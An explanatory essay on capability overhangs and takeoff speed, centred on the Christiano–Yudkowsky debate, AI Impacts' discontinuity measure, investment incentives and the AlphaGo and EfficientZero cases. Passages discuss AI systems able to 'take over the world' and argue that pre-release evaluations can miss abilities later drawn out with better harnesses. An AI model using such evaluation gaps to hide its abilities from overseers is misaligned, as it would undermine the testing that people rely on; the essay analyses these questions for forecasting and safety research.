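# Whether profit-seeking AI developers use up capability overhangs before they cause sudden jumps

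## What a capability overhang is and what counts as a sudden jump

A capability overhang is the gap between what AI systems do at a given time and what they could soon do with the hardware, ideas and trained models that already exist. If the gap is wide, whoever closes it can move the frontier (the best performance any developer has reached) a long way in one step. If developers close such gaps as soon as they open, progress should come in small steps, though these may follow one another quickly.

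People who forecast AI have disagreed for years about whether to expect sudden jumps from capability overhangs. One camp holds that companies competing for profit search so hard for improvements that no large overhang can build up. The other holds that a large gain can go unnoticed, earn nothing until it is nearly complete, or wait on slow research and construction.

### Where unused performance can sit

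The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a modern AI system in stages. In pre-training, the main training stage, a developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then fits that model for use, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Engineers then wrap the model in a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software that manages its tools, memory and steps. Once the system is built, answering each question uses computing power, and the operator can choose to use more of it. "Reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and solve harder problems as a result.

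Unused performance can collect at any of these stages, and it comes in four kinds.

A hardware overhang is computing power that has already been built but not yet put to its best use. The classic worry is that software will turn out to be the last missing piece. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes the reasoning behind this worry. The argument is that searching for a working design takes more computing than training it, and training it takes more than running it, so by the time someone finds the design, the world would already have enough machines to run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts is unpersuaded because those copies would normally replace slightly worse software already running on the same machines. On that view, spare hardware can amplify a sudden improvement in methods but can hardly produce one alone.

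Unspent money is a simpler kind of slack. A developer may know that a larger training run would produce a better model, or that more running time would produce better answers, but not have paid for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a firm can easily know how to do better and still hold back. Money counts as part of the overhang only to the extent that spending it would soon improve performance, so money for renting idle chips counts but money for financing a power station doesn't.

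An overhang can also include unused or undiscovered methods, such as a better training recipe, cleaner data, or a better harness. Every future discovery is in some sense available beforehand, so if all of them counted, the overhang would always equal the whole distance to the best machine physics allows. A sensible cut-off is to count only low-hanging improvements, meaning gains that a competent team would get soon and with few resources if it tried. An idea that needs five years of research to work counts as future progress.

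The last kind is unused ability in models that developers have already trained. A model may fail at a task under one prompt but succeed under another, or succeed once it has tools or more time. Engineers call bringing out such abilities elicitation. Days after GPT-4 came out, Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the term in this sense when he wrote that the model had a capability overhang and that nobody, including OpenAI, knew the extent of what it could do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term similarly, for the gap between base models and the same models with better harnesses or more running time. In one of their examples, the small open model Qwen3-4B matched much larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers found a better way to combine its attempts at an answer. This kind of gap can close faster than the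 others because closing it doesn't require training a new base model.

The four kinds of overhang can also add to one another. Reasoning models could have arrived earlier if running a model for longer had always helped, but as Goemans and colleagues point out, it did little for earlier models. Idle chips and unspent budgets became a significant reserve for this purpose only after reward-based training made the extra running time useful.

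Nobody can measure the size of an overhang directly, because test scores show the performance achieved so far, while the performance someone could get with more effort has to be estimated. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that there is no principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out everything a model can do, so a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A long period without sudden jumps is therefore about equally consistent with no overhang and with one that nobody has noticed, which is why the two camps argue mostly from incentives and history.

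OpenAI has recently given the phrase another meaning. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and reports that a subscriber at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median subscriber. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) extends this to the value that people, businesses and countries capture. An overhang in this sense concerns adoption, so every ChatGPT user could become a power user without any advance in frontier capabilities.

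### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A sudden jump is progress that arrives at once and equals a long stretch of progress at the earlier rate. The usual measure of its size comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which takes the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain and subtracts the years that actually passed.

Jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (trend per year) − (years elapsed)

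Suppose records had been rising by two units a year, and the last one, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new machine now reaches 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

Jumps in AI are measured on a shorter scale, in months of progress. If an index of ability rises 15 points a year and the best score six months ago was 150, the trend puts today's best at 157.5. A new release that scores 167.5 is 10 points above trend, and at 15 points a year, those 10 points are eight months of progress arriving at once. For a quantity that grows by doubling, the jump is counted in doublings. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, a release at four times the trend is two doublings, or eight months, ahead.

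Because the unit depends on the earlier rate, the same 10 points would be worth only four months if the index had been climbing by 30 points a year. A field that speeds up will therefore show smaller jumps, by this measure, for the same absolute gain. The size of a jump also depends on which trend one picks. Researchers at AI Impacts fit a straight line or an exponential curve by judgement, and they recognise a new, faster trend only after two quick steps in a row. That is tolerable for ships or cotton gins, which have a century of records, but AI indices are only a few years old, so two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether the same release was a jump.

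Catching up after a standstill does not count as a sudden jump. If nothing happens for a hundred years and then a hundred years' worth of progress comes in a day, the formula gives zero. First appearances do not count either. The first scooter took the number of scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress, so the figure is uninformative. AI Impacts treats such cases separately and argues that an important new thing would also show up in some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The result also depends on whose progress is measured. A company that was eight months behind the frontier can catch up in one leap without moving the frontier.

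AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals ten years' worth of progress and large if it equals a hundred. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten clear cases of large jumps. A 2007 jump in computer chess, worth a little over five years, does not qualify as substantial. ChatGPT is less than four years old, so a ten-year threshold would exclude nearly anything that could have happened to language models. The dispute is about jumps of several months to a few years.

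### Speed, ability and effect

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating fast progress, a jump in ability and a jump in effect on the world as the same thing.

Progress can be very fast without a sudden jump. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each improvement may bring the next one sooner, but AI Impacts notes that even a runaway loop of this sort would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little quicker than the last. Writers also use "slow" and "fast" differently when they discuss takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or transforms the economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scheme AI Impacts summarises, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if world output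 doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is fast by ordinary standards, since world output now takes about 25 years to double. Christiano expected a gap of several years between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI, which would be "moderate" in Bostrom's terms. Partly because of these differences, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* reports, writers moved from asking whether progress will be fast or slow to asking whether it will be continuous.

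AI's effects can jump without a jump in its abilities. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate of improvement, society changes completely. Chatbots are a milder example. Small language models could barely write a coherent sentence and larger ones wrote well enough to be sold as products, though *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the improvement in between as rapid but continuous. Conversely, a jump in ability can leave the economy unchanged while regulators keep the product off the market.

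When an overhang closes, it produces a jump in ability, but not necessarily in adoption or economic output. The sudden arrival of chatbots in daily life is therefore poor evidence that an overhang existed, and smooth growth in economic output is poor evidence against one. Christiano defines takeoff by economic output, so his definition cannot settle whether there was an overhang either.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on whether the observer is inside or outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about the systems AI companies run internally. If a laboratory normally holds each model for eight months before release but releases its newest one immediately, the public sees a leap of 10 points over trend on the index above, while the laboratory's own records show a straight line. Conversely, a laboratory could make a real leap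 internally but release weakened versions over the following year, so the public curve stays smooth. Published scores alone cannot distinguish these cases from an ordinary jump or an ordinary trend without the date each model was finished.

### Where the dispute began, and what hangs on it

The argument took its familiar form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley note in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that the two debated again in person in June 2011. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years.

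Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, restated the gradual view for machine learning, arguing that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. He and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of written dialogues in 2021, where the term "overhang" was important to the argument. Yudkowsky pointed to the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in the brain brought language, mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting for those skills, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness. Although Christiano defended the gradual view, Alexander reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

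Whether AI ability jumps mainly affects how much warning people get. If ability grows without jumps, people can study systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, learn from their failures, and win governments' support. If it jumps, they must prepare beforehand, without trial and error, and a single developer may end up far ahead of everyone else. An eight-month jump leaves them eight months less time to prepare than they had expected. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety, and *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes only that it seems more likely to end well overall.

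Unused ability in trained models raises a more immediate version of the problem because developers and regulators rely heavily on tests run before release. Goemans and colleagues argue that these tests become less reliable when outsiders later achieve large gains with a better harness or more running time. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) people have already downloaded.

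## The argument that profit leaves few gains unused

The case against large overhangs starts from incentives. Whoever makes a big improvement that is within reach stands to get rich, so somebody has probably made it already. Christiano's 2018 essay arguing for a gradual takeoff relied on this reasoning, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the essay as partly a return to Hanson's old arguments. Christiano refined the argument in September 2021, when Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and the two then debated it in an online chat. He refined it again that November.

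### From a slightly worse system to an earlier one

The 2018 argument rests on four premises:

1. Developers optimise AI systems for usefulness.
2. A slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to build, so somebody can build it sooner.
3. The slightly worse version is worth nearly as much.
4. People with money can see this coming and will pay for it.

If all four hold, a less capable system will already be in use and making money by the time anyone builds the powerful one, and the powerful one will be only a small improvement on it.

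The premise about usefulness applies only to what developers are trying to improve. In the passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, Christiano expects smooth progress there but accepts that features nobody is trying to improve change quickly all the time. His argument therefore allows a chatbot's chess to improve suddenly between versions while the answers that customers pay for improve gradually. He applies the same reasoning to generality, the ability to handle almost any kind of task. If generality is very useful, designers will give up speed or low cost to get it early, so it should appear first in weak, clumsy systems and not in one that is already powerful.

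Christiano argues that if a developer can raise $X to train a system that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone six months earlier to raise $X/2 and train a system that could merely transform the world. That person would have had six months of enormous profits. Christiano uses the six months and the $X/2 as illustrations and doesn't derive either figure.

Suppose X, the cost of the decisive system, is $10 billion. By this reasoning, somebody should have spent $5 billion on a weaker system six months earlier, and $2.5 billion on a still weaker one six months before that. The figure falls to about $310 million after five halvings, two and a half years before the decisive system. The decisive system would therefore follow a series of cheaper, weaker systems, each of which paid for itself. Christiano also gives a military version of the argument. If a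 system would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a fairly large advantage and used it to take the owner's assets.

Yudkowsky agrees that a more primitive version should earn a lot of money if the technology, the abilities it brings and the world's response to those abilities all rise without thresholds. He denies that they do. He thinks the system from six months earlier may share nearly all the parts of the decisive one and still do almost nothing that matters. The profit argument depends mainly on the premise that such earlier systems are worth buying, because otherwise investors have nothing to pay for.

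The premise about investors is a forecast. In 2021 Christiano estimated annual research spending at roughly $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware. He imagined spending would reach trillions by the time AI became transformative, with skilled labour as the main remaining limit. Yudkowsky doubted that AI could earn profits on that scale while regulators kept it out of so much of the economy. AI spending has since risen steeply, which favours Christiano on this point.

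### Typical fields and the frontier

In November 2021, while arguing with Yudkowsky over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play, Christiano reduced his position to two claims. The first is that many people will generally be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. The second is that if many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, a giant jump would surprise him, and he doesn't expect such jumps to make up most of the progress.

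Christiano says that both claims describe what is typically true, and that he is guessing transformative AI will be typical. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten valuable problems are crowded and that nine in ten crowded problems go without a giant jump. Together, the two claims then give at least an 81 per cent chance of no giant jump on a valuable problem, so quite a few exceptions would be consistent with his view. Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance. He told Yudkowsky that nobody could win much by citing isolated events to which he would have given a 10 per cent chance anyway. To beat him, a rival forecaster would have to give those events higher odds beforehand without losing more on the many occasions when nothing dramatic happened.

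That is a fair rule for scoring forecasts, though it makes the argument slow to refute. Christiano said he would regard his view as seriously challenged if big AI applications came from clever insights in fields that few people were working on. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that his view depends on transformative AI coming from mainstream work, meaning work that attracts more effort than language models did in 2021. He estimated that the language model field was then still three to four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. If the decisive method comes from an area where almost nobody is spending money, his two claims hardly apply.

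The argument also applies only to frontier projects. Yudkowsky asked about an AI system that starts working only after someone tells its builders about batch normalisation, a standard way to stabilise neural network training. Christiano replied that this would happen all the time to individual projects but not to the state of the art, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements.

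Christiano allowed that a newcomer could improve faster than the leaders and overtake them. The frontier would jump if the newcomer waited to release a product until it was well ahead. If it released one while still slightly worse than the leader, everyone could anticipate the overtaking. Christiano thought the early release was more likely, because a slightly inferior product is usually worth selling.

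### How large a gain can lie untouched

Firms have more reason to attempt an improvement when it would earn more money. Suppose an improvement costs $100 million to try and would earn $300 million if it worked. At a 20 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth $60 million on average, which is less than it costs, so a sensible firm won't try it. If the same improvement would earn $3 billion, the attempt is worth $600 million on average, and somebody will try it.

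| Earnings if it works | Average earnings at a 20% chance | Lowest chance that justifies spending $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $60 million | 33% |
| $3 billion | $600 million | 3.3% |
| $30 billion | $6 billion | 0.33% |

As potential profits grow, firms can afford to pursue less promising leads. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even when it is unclear whether a field is about to become very profitable, higher stakes will draw more speculative investment. He expects surprises "out of left field" to become milder as the stakes go up.

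The same arithmetic shows how large an unused gain can be. A firm passes over an improvement when its earnings, multiplied by the chance of success, are less than its cost, so the largest gain that can go unused is the cost divided by that chance. In the example, this is $100 million divided by 0.2, or $500 million. If developers think the idea has only a 1 per cent chance, the limit rises to $10 billion. Because the formula uses the chance that developers estimate, an idea that would almost certainly work can go unused despite being worth billions of dollars if every laboratory gives it a 1 per cent chance. The profit motive therefore works strongly against overhangs that people can recognise, but much less against those they misjudge.

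The argument also limits only how much profit goes unused, which could be small even when the gap in ability is large. A method could greatly improve a model's mathematics but add little to anyone's sales, and developers would then have little financial reason to use it.

The atomic bomb is the historical case that worries Christiano most. In another discussion from September 2021, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he called it the outer limit of what he finds plausible for AI, with someone able to spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. He still thinks money explains a good deal of the case, and that it is no coincidence the breakthrough came from a country spending so heavily on weapons. He estimates that the United States accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending when it built the bomb, and that the Manhattan Project took a couple of per cent of total munitions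 spending.

A developer can also make up for lacking a rival's idea by spending more on hardware. Christiano guessed that a doubling of hardware is worth about as much as a year of progress in AI software. At that rate, a developer with four times the computing power could match a team whose secret method put it two years ahead. Yudkowsky thought a doubling of hardware might bring progress forward by only three months. On his estimate, matching the same lead would take eight doublings, or 256 times the hardware, which is more than any fundraising round could buy. How far a clever method could carry one team ahead of the others therefore depends heavily on how much progress a doubling of hardware is worth, and the two estimates differ by a factor of four.

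Christiano added that firms can pool large sums and large staffs, and that big coalitions systematically beat small ones. Yudkowsky answered that small teams had repeatedly beaten big corporations in the software industry between 1980 and 2000, and said he could not reconcile this with Christiano's model. Christiano didn't address the example and asked for predictions instead. The example deserved an answer, because software in those years was a valuable field with many people in it. A partial answer is that a few people with cheap machines could then write a good program, so size gave little advantage, whereas a leading AI model needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips and staff.

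### A test for surprise, and conditions that weaken the argument

In his September exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano offered a test of his view. He said he is surprised when $X of research yields something worth much more than $X. He isn't surprised when research yields far less than it cost, or even when it returns ten times its cost in a case someone chose because it had worked.

It makes sense to allow for higher returns in hand-picked cases, because if one project in ten succeeds, the winners must return ten times their cost for the whole set to break even. Christiano would not be much surprised if an industry that spends $1 billion a year on development went from no profit to $1 billion a year. But he calls it crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then take in $100 billion a year, let alone spend $100 million and take over the world.

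Applying the test properly requires knowing how many attempts failed, which companies seldom publish. If a hundred firms each spent the same amount and only one succeeded, a hundredfold return for the winner would mean that the group as a whole broke even. If only ten firms had tried, the same win would give them an average return of tenfold, and the firms that hadn't tried would seem to have missed an obvious opportunity.

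Christiano also named conditions under which he would trust the argument less. One is that AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful before the investment has built up. He said in 2021 that if AI became powerful enough to rebuild the solar system in 2025, his prediction would have been wrong and important assumptions behind it would have failed.

A sudden surge in spending could also cause a jump. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He equates each doubling of hardware with about a year of progress. Ten times the hardware is about 3.3 doublings, so if all the extra money went on machines, it would buy more than three years of progress at once. The argument that profit-seeking prevents jumps assumes that investment rises along with the value of the technology.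 If investors hold back for years and then all invest at once, their money causes a jump instead. Christiano attributes part of the leap in the game of Go to a large laboratory taking over a problem on which individual programmers had been setting the pace.

He also thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people will not or cannot use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. The unused ability would have accumulated in the meantime.

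### How much of the value a developer keeps

An improvement's value to the world usually differs from what its developer earns, though the example so far has treated them as equal. Suppose the improvement is worth $3 billion to the world, but competition and copying leave its developer with a tenth of that, or $300 million. The attempt is again worth only $60 million to the developer, so nobody makes it.

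The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while most of the rest went to consumers. At that rate, the developer in the example would keep $66 million if it succeeded, which is less than the attempt costs. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across the American economy, and an AI company that runs its models on its own servers can hide its methods better than a firm whose product anyone can take apart. Such a company may well keep several times that share, but nothing close to all of the value.

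Yudkowsky raised the same problem when he and Christiano tried to agree on a bet about Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model. He pointed out that if several firms sold similar tools, they could earn much less than the value their tools produced, and their earnings might not rise much as the technology improved.

In the November discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky used machine translation as a concrete case, and both expected excellent translation to bring in little money. Christiano's rough forecast for 2024 was that Google would be well in the lead and give most of its translation away as an extra, and that revenue across the whole area would be tens of millions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky thought that translation could generate huge economic value and that hardly anyone was trying new ideas in it. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on it, most of them applying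 existing techniques to another language or making small changes to get a publication.

Christiano asked why the same neglect wouldn't also limit transformative AI to slow, boring progress. Neglect slows a field while it lasts, but it also lets untried ideas accumulate. If the field later becomes lucrative, the people who rush in will find many easy improvements. A sudden jump requires neglect followed by attention, which is more likely for a technology whose earnings lag far behind its value.

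Competition can also push firms to try too much. Suppose a better method would create only $200 million of new value but would move $1 billion of existing sales to whichever firm had it first. A 20 per cent chance of success is worth $40 million in new value, which doesn't justify spending $100 million. But a firm that would also take its rivals' sales values that chance at $240 million, so it makes the attempt. Its rivals can reason the same way. If five firms make independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent, even though each firm's expected winnings shrink as others join.

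Whether firms race to develop an improvement or wait for someone else to pay for it depends on how long they can keep it to themselves. A method that makes a product visibly better and stays secret for a year is worth racing for, but firms have good reason to wait if competitors can copy it within weeks from a published paper or a departing employee, because it then earns its inventor little. Leftover gains are therefore more likely among methods that are expensive to establish and cheap to imitate. Racing is probably the stronger effect at the frontier, where a handful of companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

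### Whether investors notice in time

Even a large private reward has no effect if nobody sees it. Yudkowsky raised this objection in September 2021, when share prices around Evergrande, a Chinese property developer in deep financial trouble, were falling sharply. He had begun reading about the company's problems several weeks earlier. As Christiano and colleagues record, he added that investors should also have reacted earlier to Covid and to the American mortgage market. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter. He asked why wise investment should force the economic effects of AI to come early and smoothly if even these markets react late and abruptly.

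Christiano replied that the market had fallen 1.5 per cent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks. He left readers to draw their own lesson, but on those numbers most of the fall had been gradual. Yudkowsky responded that 2 per cent was close to noise and that he had meant the wider swings in shares near Evergrande itself.

The objection confuses sudden price movements with late ones. Even a market that works perfectly jumps when real news arrives, so sharp movements alone don't show that investors had missed anything. Late movements are a more serious problem for the argument. Information about Covid was public for weeks before most prices moved, which shows that thousands of well-paid people can miss something large for a while. A firm that overlooks a research direction gets slower feedback than share traders do, so its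 mistake could last for years.

Vaccine factories are perhaps a closer parallel to research than share prices are. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that if investors acted on every foreseeable profit, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready before the pandemic. He describes that imaginary world as one without price ceilings, and so concedes that part of the problem was companies' limited ability to profit from the vaccines rather than a lack of foresight. A company that expects governments to hold down its prices in an emergency has less reason to build factories for one.

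Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, poses a different problem for Christiano's argument. In 2021 he estimated that its lead over competitors let it charge ten times as much for its processors as it otherwise could. He predicted that rivals would erode this margin and that Nvidia's shares would lag those of other companies exposed to AI, and he proposed TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, for comparison. Over the following three years Nvidia's shares rose many times as much as TSMC's. The margin was widely known, and some of the richest companies in the world wanted to erode it. An opportunity can evidently stay open for years when exploiting it requires matching a rival's engineering, software and supply chain.

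The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023) looked for foresight in a much larger market. In *AGI and the EMH* they asked whether long-term interest rates show any sign that investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief, if widespread, should make lenders scarce and push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard textbook relation captures the idea:

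Real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Suppose impatience adds 1 percentage point to the real interest rate and each percentage point of expected growth adds another. Expected growth of 2 per cent then gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 20 per cent gives 21 per cent. If people expected 2 per cent growth and a 10 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be 13 per cent. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, real rates on long-term bonds were far below 13 per cent, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

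One common reply is that the effect could run the other way, because a worker who thinks AI will abolish wages and enrich the owners of capital has a strong reason to save more now, which pushes interest rates down. A trader who is sure that markets are wrong may also have to wait years for others to agree, and collects nothing if the catastrophe arrives first.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this is consistent with investors lowering their expectations of growth or coming to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. If the releases had persuaded bondholders that explosive economic growth was near, one would expect yields to have risen.

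These findings matter less to Christiano's argument than they might seem to. Bond prices reflect the beliefs of savers in general, including pension funds and central banks, whereas funding an AI laboratory takes only a few convinced backers. Low interest rates even help those backers by making it cheaper to finance research with distant returns. Low rates could also mean either that investors overlooked a coming transformation, as Yudkowsky would suspect, or that they correctly judged it far off.

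## How the number of people working on a problem affects the size of jumps

Even if investors pay for every promising line of research, progress will be smooth only if each discovery is small compared with the field's total progress. Christiano expects this in crowded fields, where many people contribute to that total.

### Many small gains and the rare large one

Ten successive gains of 10 per cent multiply performance by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would see a large jump, although no single step was larger than 10 per cent. Suppose a lone inventor would take ten years to find all ten gains, while a larger group would take one. Each gain is still 10 per cent, but it equals about five weeks of progress at the group's rate, compared with a year at the lone inventor's.

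Progress is steadier when more researchers work on a problem, because their good and bad luck averages out. If each researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement in a given year, a hundred researchers will find ten on average, and the actual number will typically differ from that by about three, or 30 per cent. Ten thousand researchers will find about a thousand, typically varying by only 3 per cent. This assumes that they succeed or fail independently. If they are all waiting for the same new chip, or all wrongly believe that an idea is hopeless, adding more researchers won't make progress steadier.

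In a discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman argued that individual advances average out fairly well into steady progress in technology generally, including computer science, because thousands or millions of people contribute and the gains are not concentrated in a few ideas. He still expects AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI improves its own hardware and software, but he thinks a massive leap from one new algorithm at the same time would be a separate and unlikely coincidence.

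The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt finds the smoothness of AI progress harder to explain. He writes in *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* that machine learning has had relatively few important advances, and that he would expect each to cause a spike. An aircraft improves steadily because engineers work on its many parts at once, but an AI model has few parts worth improving separately. The hardware and software used to train it have many more, so improvements to them may explain some of the smoothness. A reader replied that most discoveries probably have little impact, and that the big ones tend to come early because people look for them first.

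All of this depends on how rare very large gains are. Suppose we measure gains on a scale where they add up, such as doublings of efficiency, and call the smallest gain one unit. A common model for quantities with occasional extreme values is the Pareto distribution:

Chance that a gain exceeds x units = 1 ÷ x^α

The exponent α sets how quickly large gains become rare. If α is 2, a gain ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. The largest of 100 gains is then typically about 10 units, or 5 per cent of the total, and the largest of 10,000 is about 100 units, or 0.5 per cent. With more discoveries, the largest gain is a smaller share of the total, as Christiano's argument requires.

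If α is 0.5, a gain ten times as large is only about three times as rare. The largest of 100 gains is then typically about 10,000 units, and the largest of 10,000 is about 100 million. The total grows no faster than the largest gain, which on average accounts for at least half of all progress however many people are working. Once α falls below 1, adding people no longer shrinks the largest gain's share towards zero. It is hard to tell from a short record whether α for AI is above or below 1, because the discovery that would dominate the total may not have happened yet.

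### Go and the arrival of a large laboratory

Go programs improved by about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015. A stone is the unit of head start that a stronger player gives a weaker one. By 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs. In 2016 AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals.

Christiano at first thought the jump in Go performance was modest (Christiano and colleagues). He read DeepMind's figures as showing that an early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, about what the old trend would have produced in four years. But its successor AlphaGo Zero, which he calls AlphaZero, gained about eight more stones. After allowing for the extra computing power, he granted that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

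Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones in hindsight because they made the history look predictable. He thought that going from fifth-dan amateur to top professional in four years was a huge leap. Christiano replied that the trend graph dated from 2014, but he redid the sum in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. He put earlier progress at 200 points a year and AlphaGo Zero at about 3,200 points above the 2012 program. With five years between the two:

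3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead

He subtracted at least two years for more powerful hardware during play, and a little more because training by self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences at the top. That left seven to nine years. In a later edit, he said his best guess was "probably 10 years ahead" and agreed that this was much bigger than five.

The estimated lead depends heavily on the assumed trend. DeepMind counted one stone as 230 Elo points, so a trend of one stone a year gives a lead of about nine years before any deductions, rather than eleven. Go is therefore a borderline case by AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a substantial jump. AI Impacts named Go, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check in a list of research projects quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*.

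Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to the move from tiny teams to a large laboratory, since even the prototype took much more engineering than any earlier Go program. Yudkowsky sees the jump as evidence that AI can leap past its trend, and has repeatedly said that it should have surprised Christiano. They agree that the jump was large but disagree about whether the last steps to transformative AI will resemble it. If Christiano's explanation is right, a similar jump at today's frontier would require a newcomer with many times the resources of the existing laboratories, or a line of work those laboratories had neglected.

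### EfficientZero and a neglected benchmark

The 2021 argument over EfficientZero was about a much smaller field. EfficientZero learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, whereas DeepMind's earlier MuZero needed 20 billion, or 200 million in a version that reuses old frames. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view in the part of AI research closest to general intelligence.

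Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that the gain should be measured in frames, though nobody knew exactly how large it was. EfficientZero's average scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more play the older methods would have needed to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed about four times as much, comparing EfficientZero with the more efficient version of MuZero. Christiano found this believable but suspected the true figure was higher.

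He also guessed that methods had improved fourfold and then twofold over the two previous years, which is one doubling every eight months. At that rate, another fourfold gain would have taken 16 months. It took about 12, so EfficientZero was only about four months ahead of trend. A tenfold gain would have put it nearly 15 months ahead.

Few people had worked on the benchmark, which was about two years old. MuZero had never held the record on it. SPR, a program from a much smaller academic group, held it in late 2020. EfficientZero largely combined SPR's more detailed way of predicting the game with MuZero's method of searching ahead through possible moves, and Christiano thought just joining the two would have beaten the record. He estimated the problem was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

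Beth Barnes, commenting on the exchange, was puzzled that DeepMind hadn't already tried the central idea, which seemed obvious to her and had been under discussion since about 2018. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, pointed out that DeepMind considers learning from less data important for general AI, so its neglect of the problem counts somewhat against the claim that people working towards general AI will keep progress smooth. Christiano doubted that DeepMind cared much about this benchmark. He said that if DeepMind had made a similar effort and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of big progress.

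Christiano concluded that EfficientZero's result was mildly surprising at most. He would be truly surprised if it became a crucial ingredient in something valuable, such as robotics. Yudkowsky concluded that the research leading into general AI could be just as neglected, with few people having worked on it since a prototype two years earlier. He added that anyone who learns little from EfficientZero should also learn little from most of a graph he had posted earlier as possible evidence for Christiano's view. That seems right, because neither smooth progress nor a jump on a minor benchmark shows what happens in a crowded field.

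### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps across a much wider range of technologies. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty, and also searched Google Images for graphs that showed abrupt changes. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and left about fifty suggestions unfinished or unexamined. Because they went looking for jumps, their figures are roughly an upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

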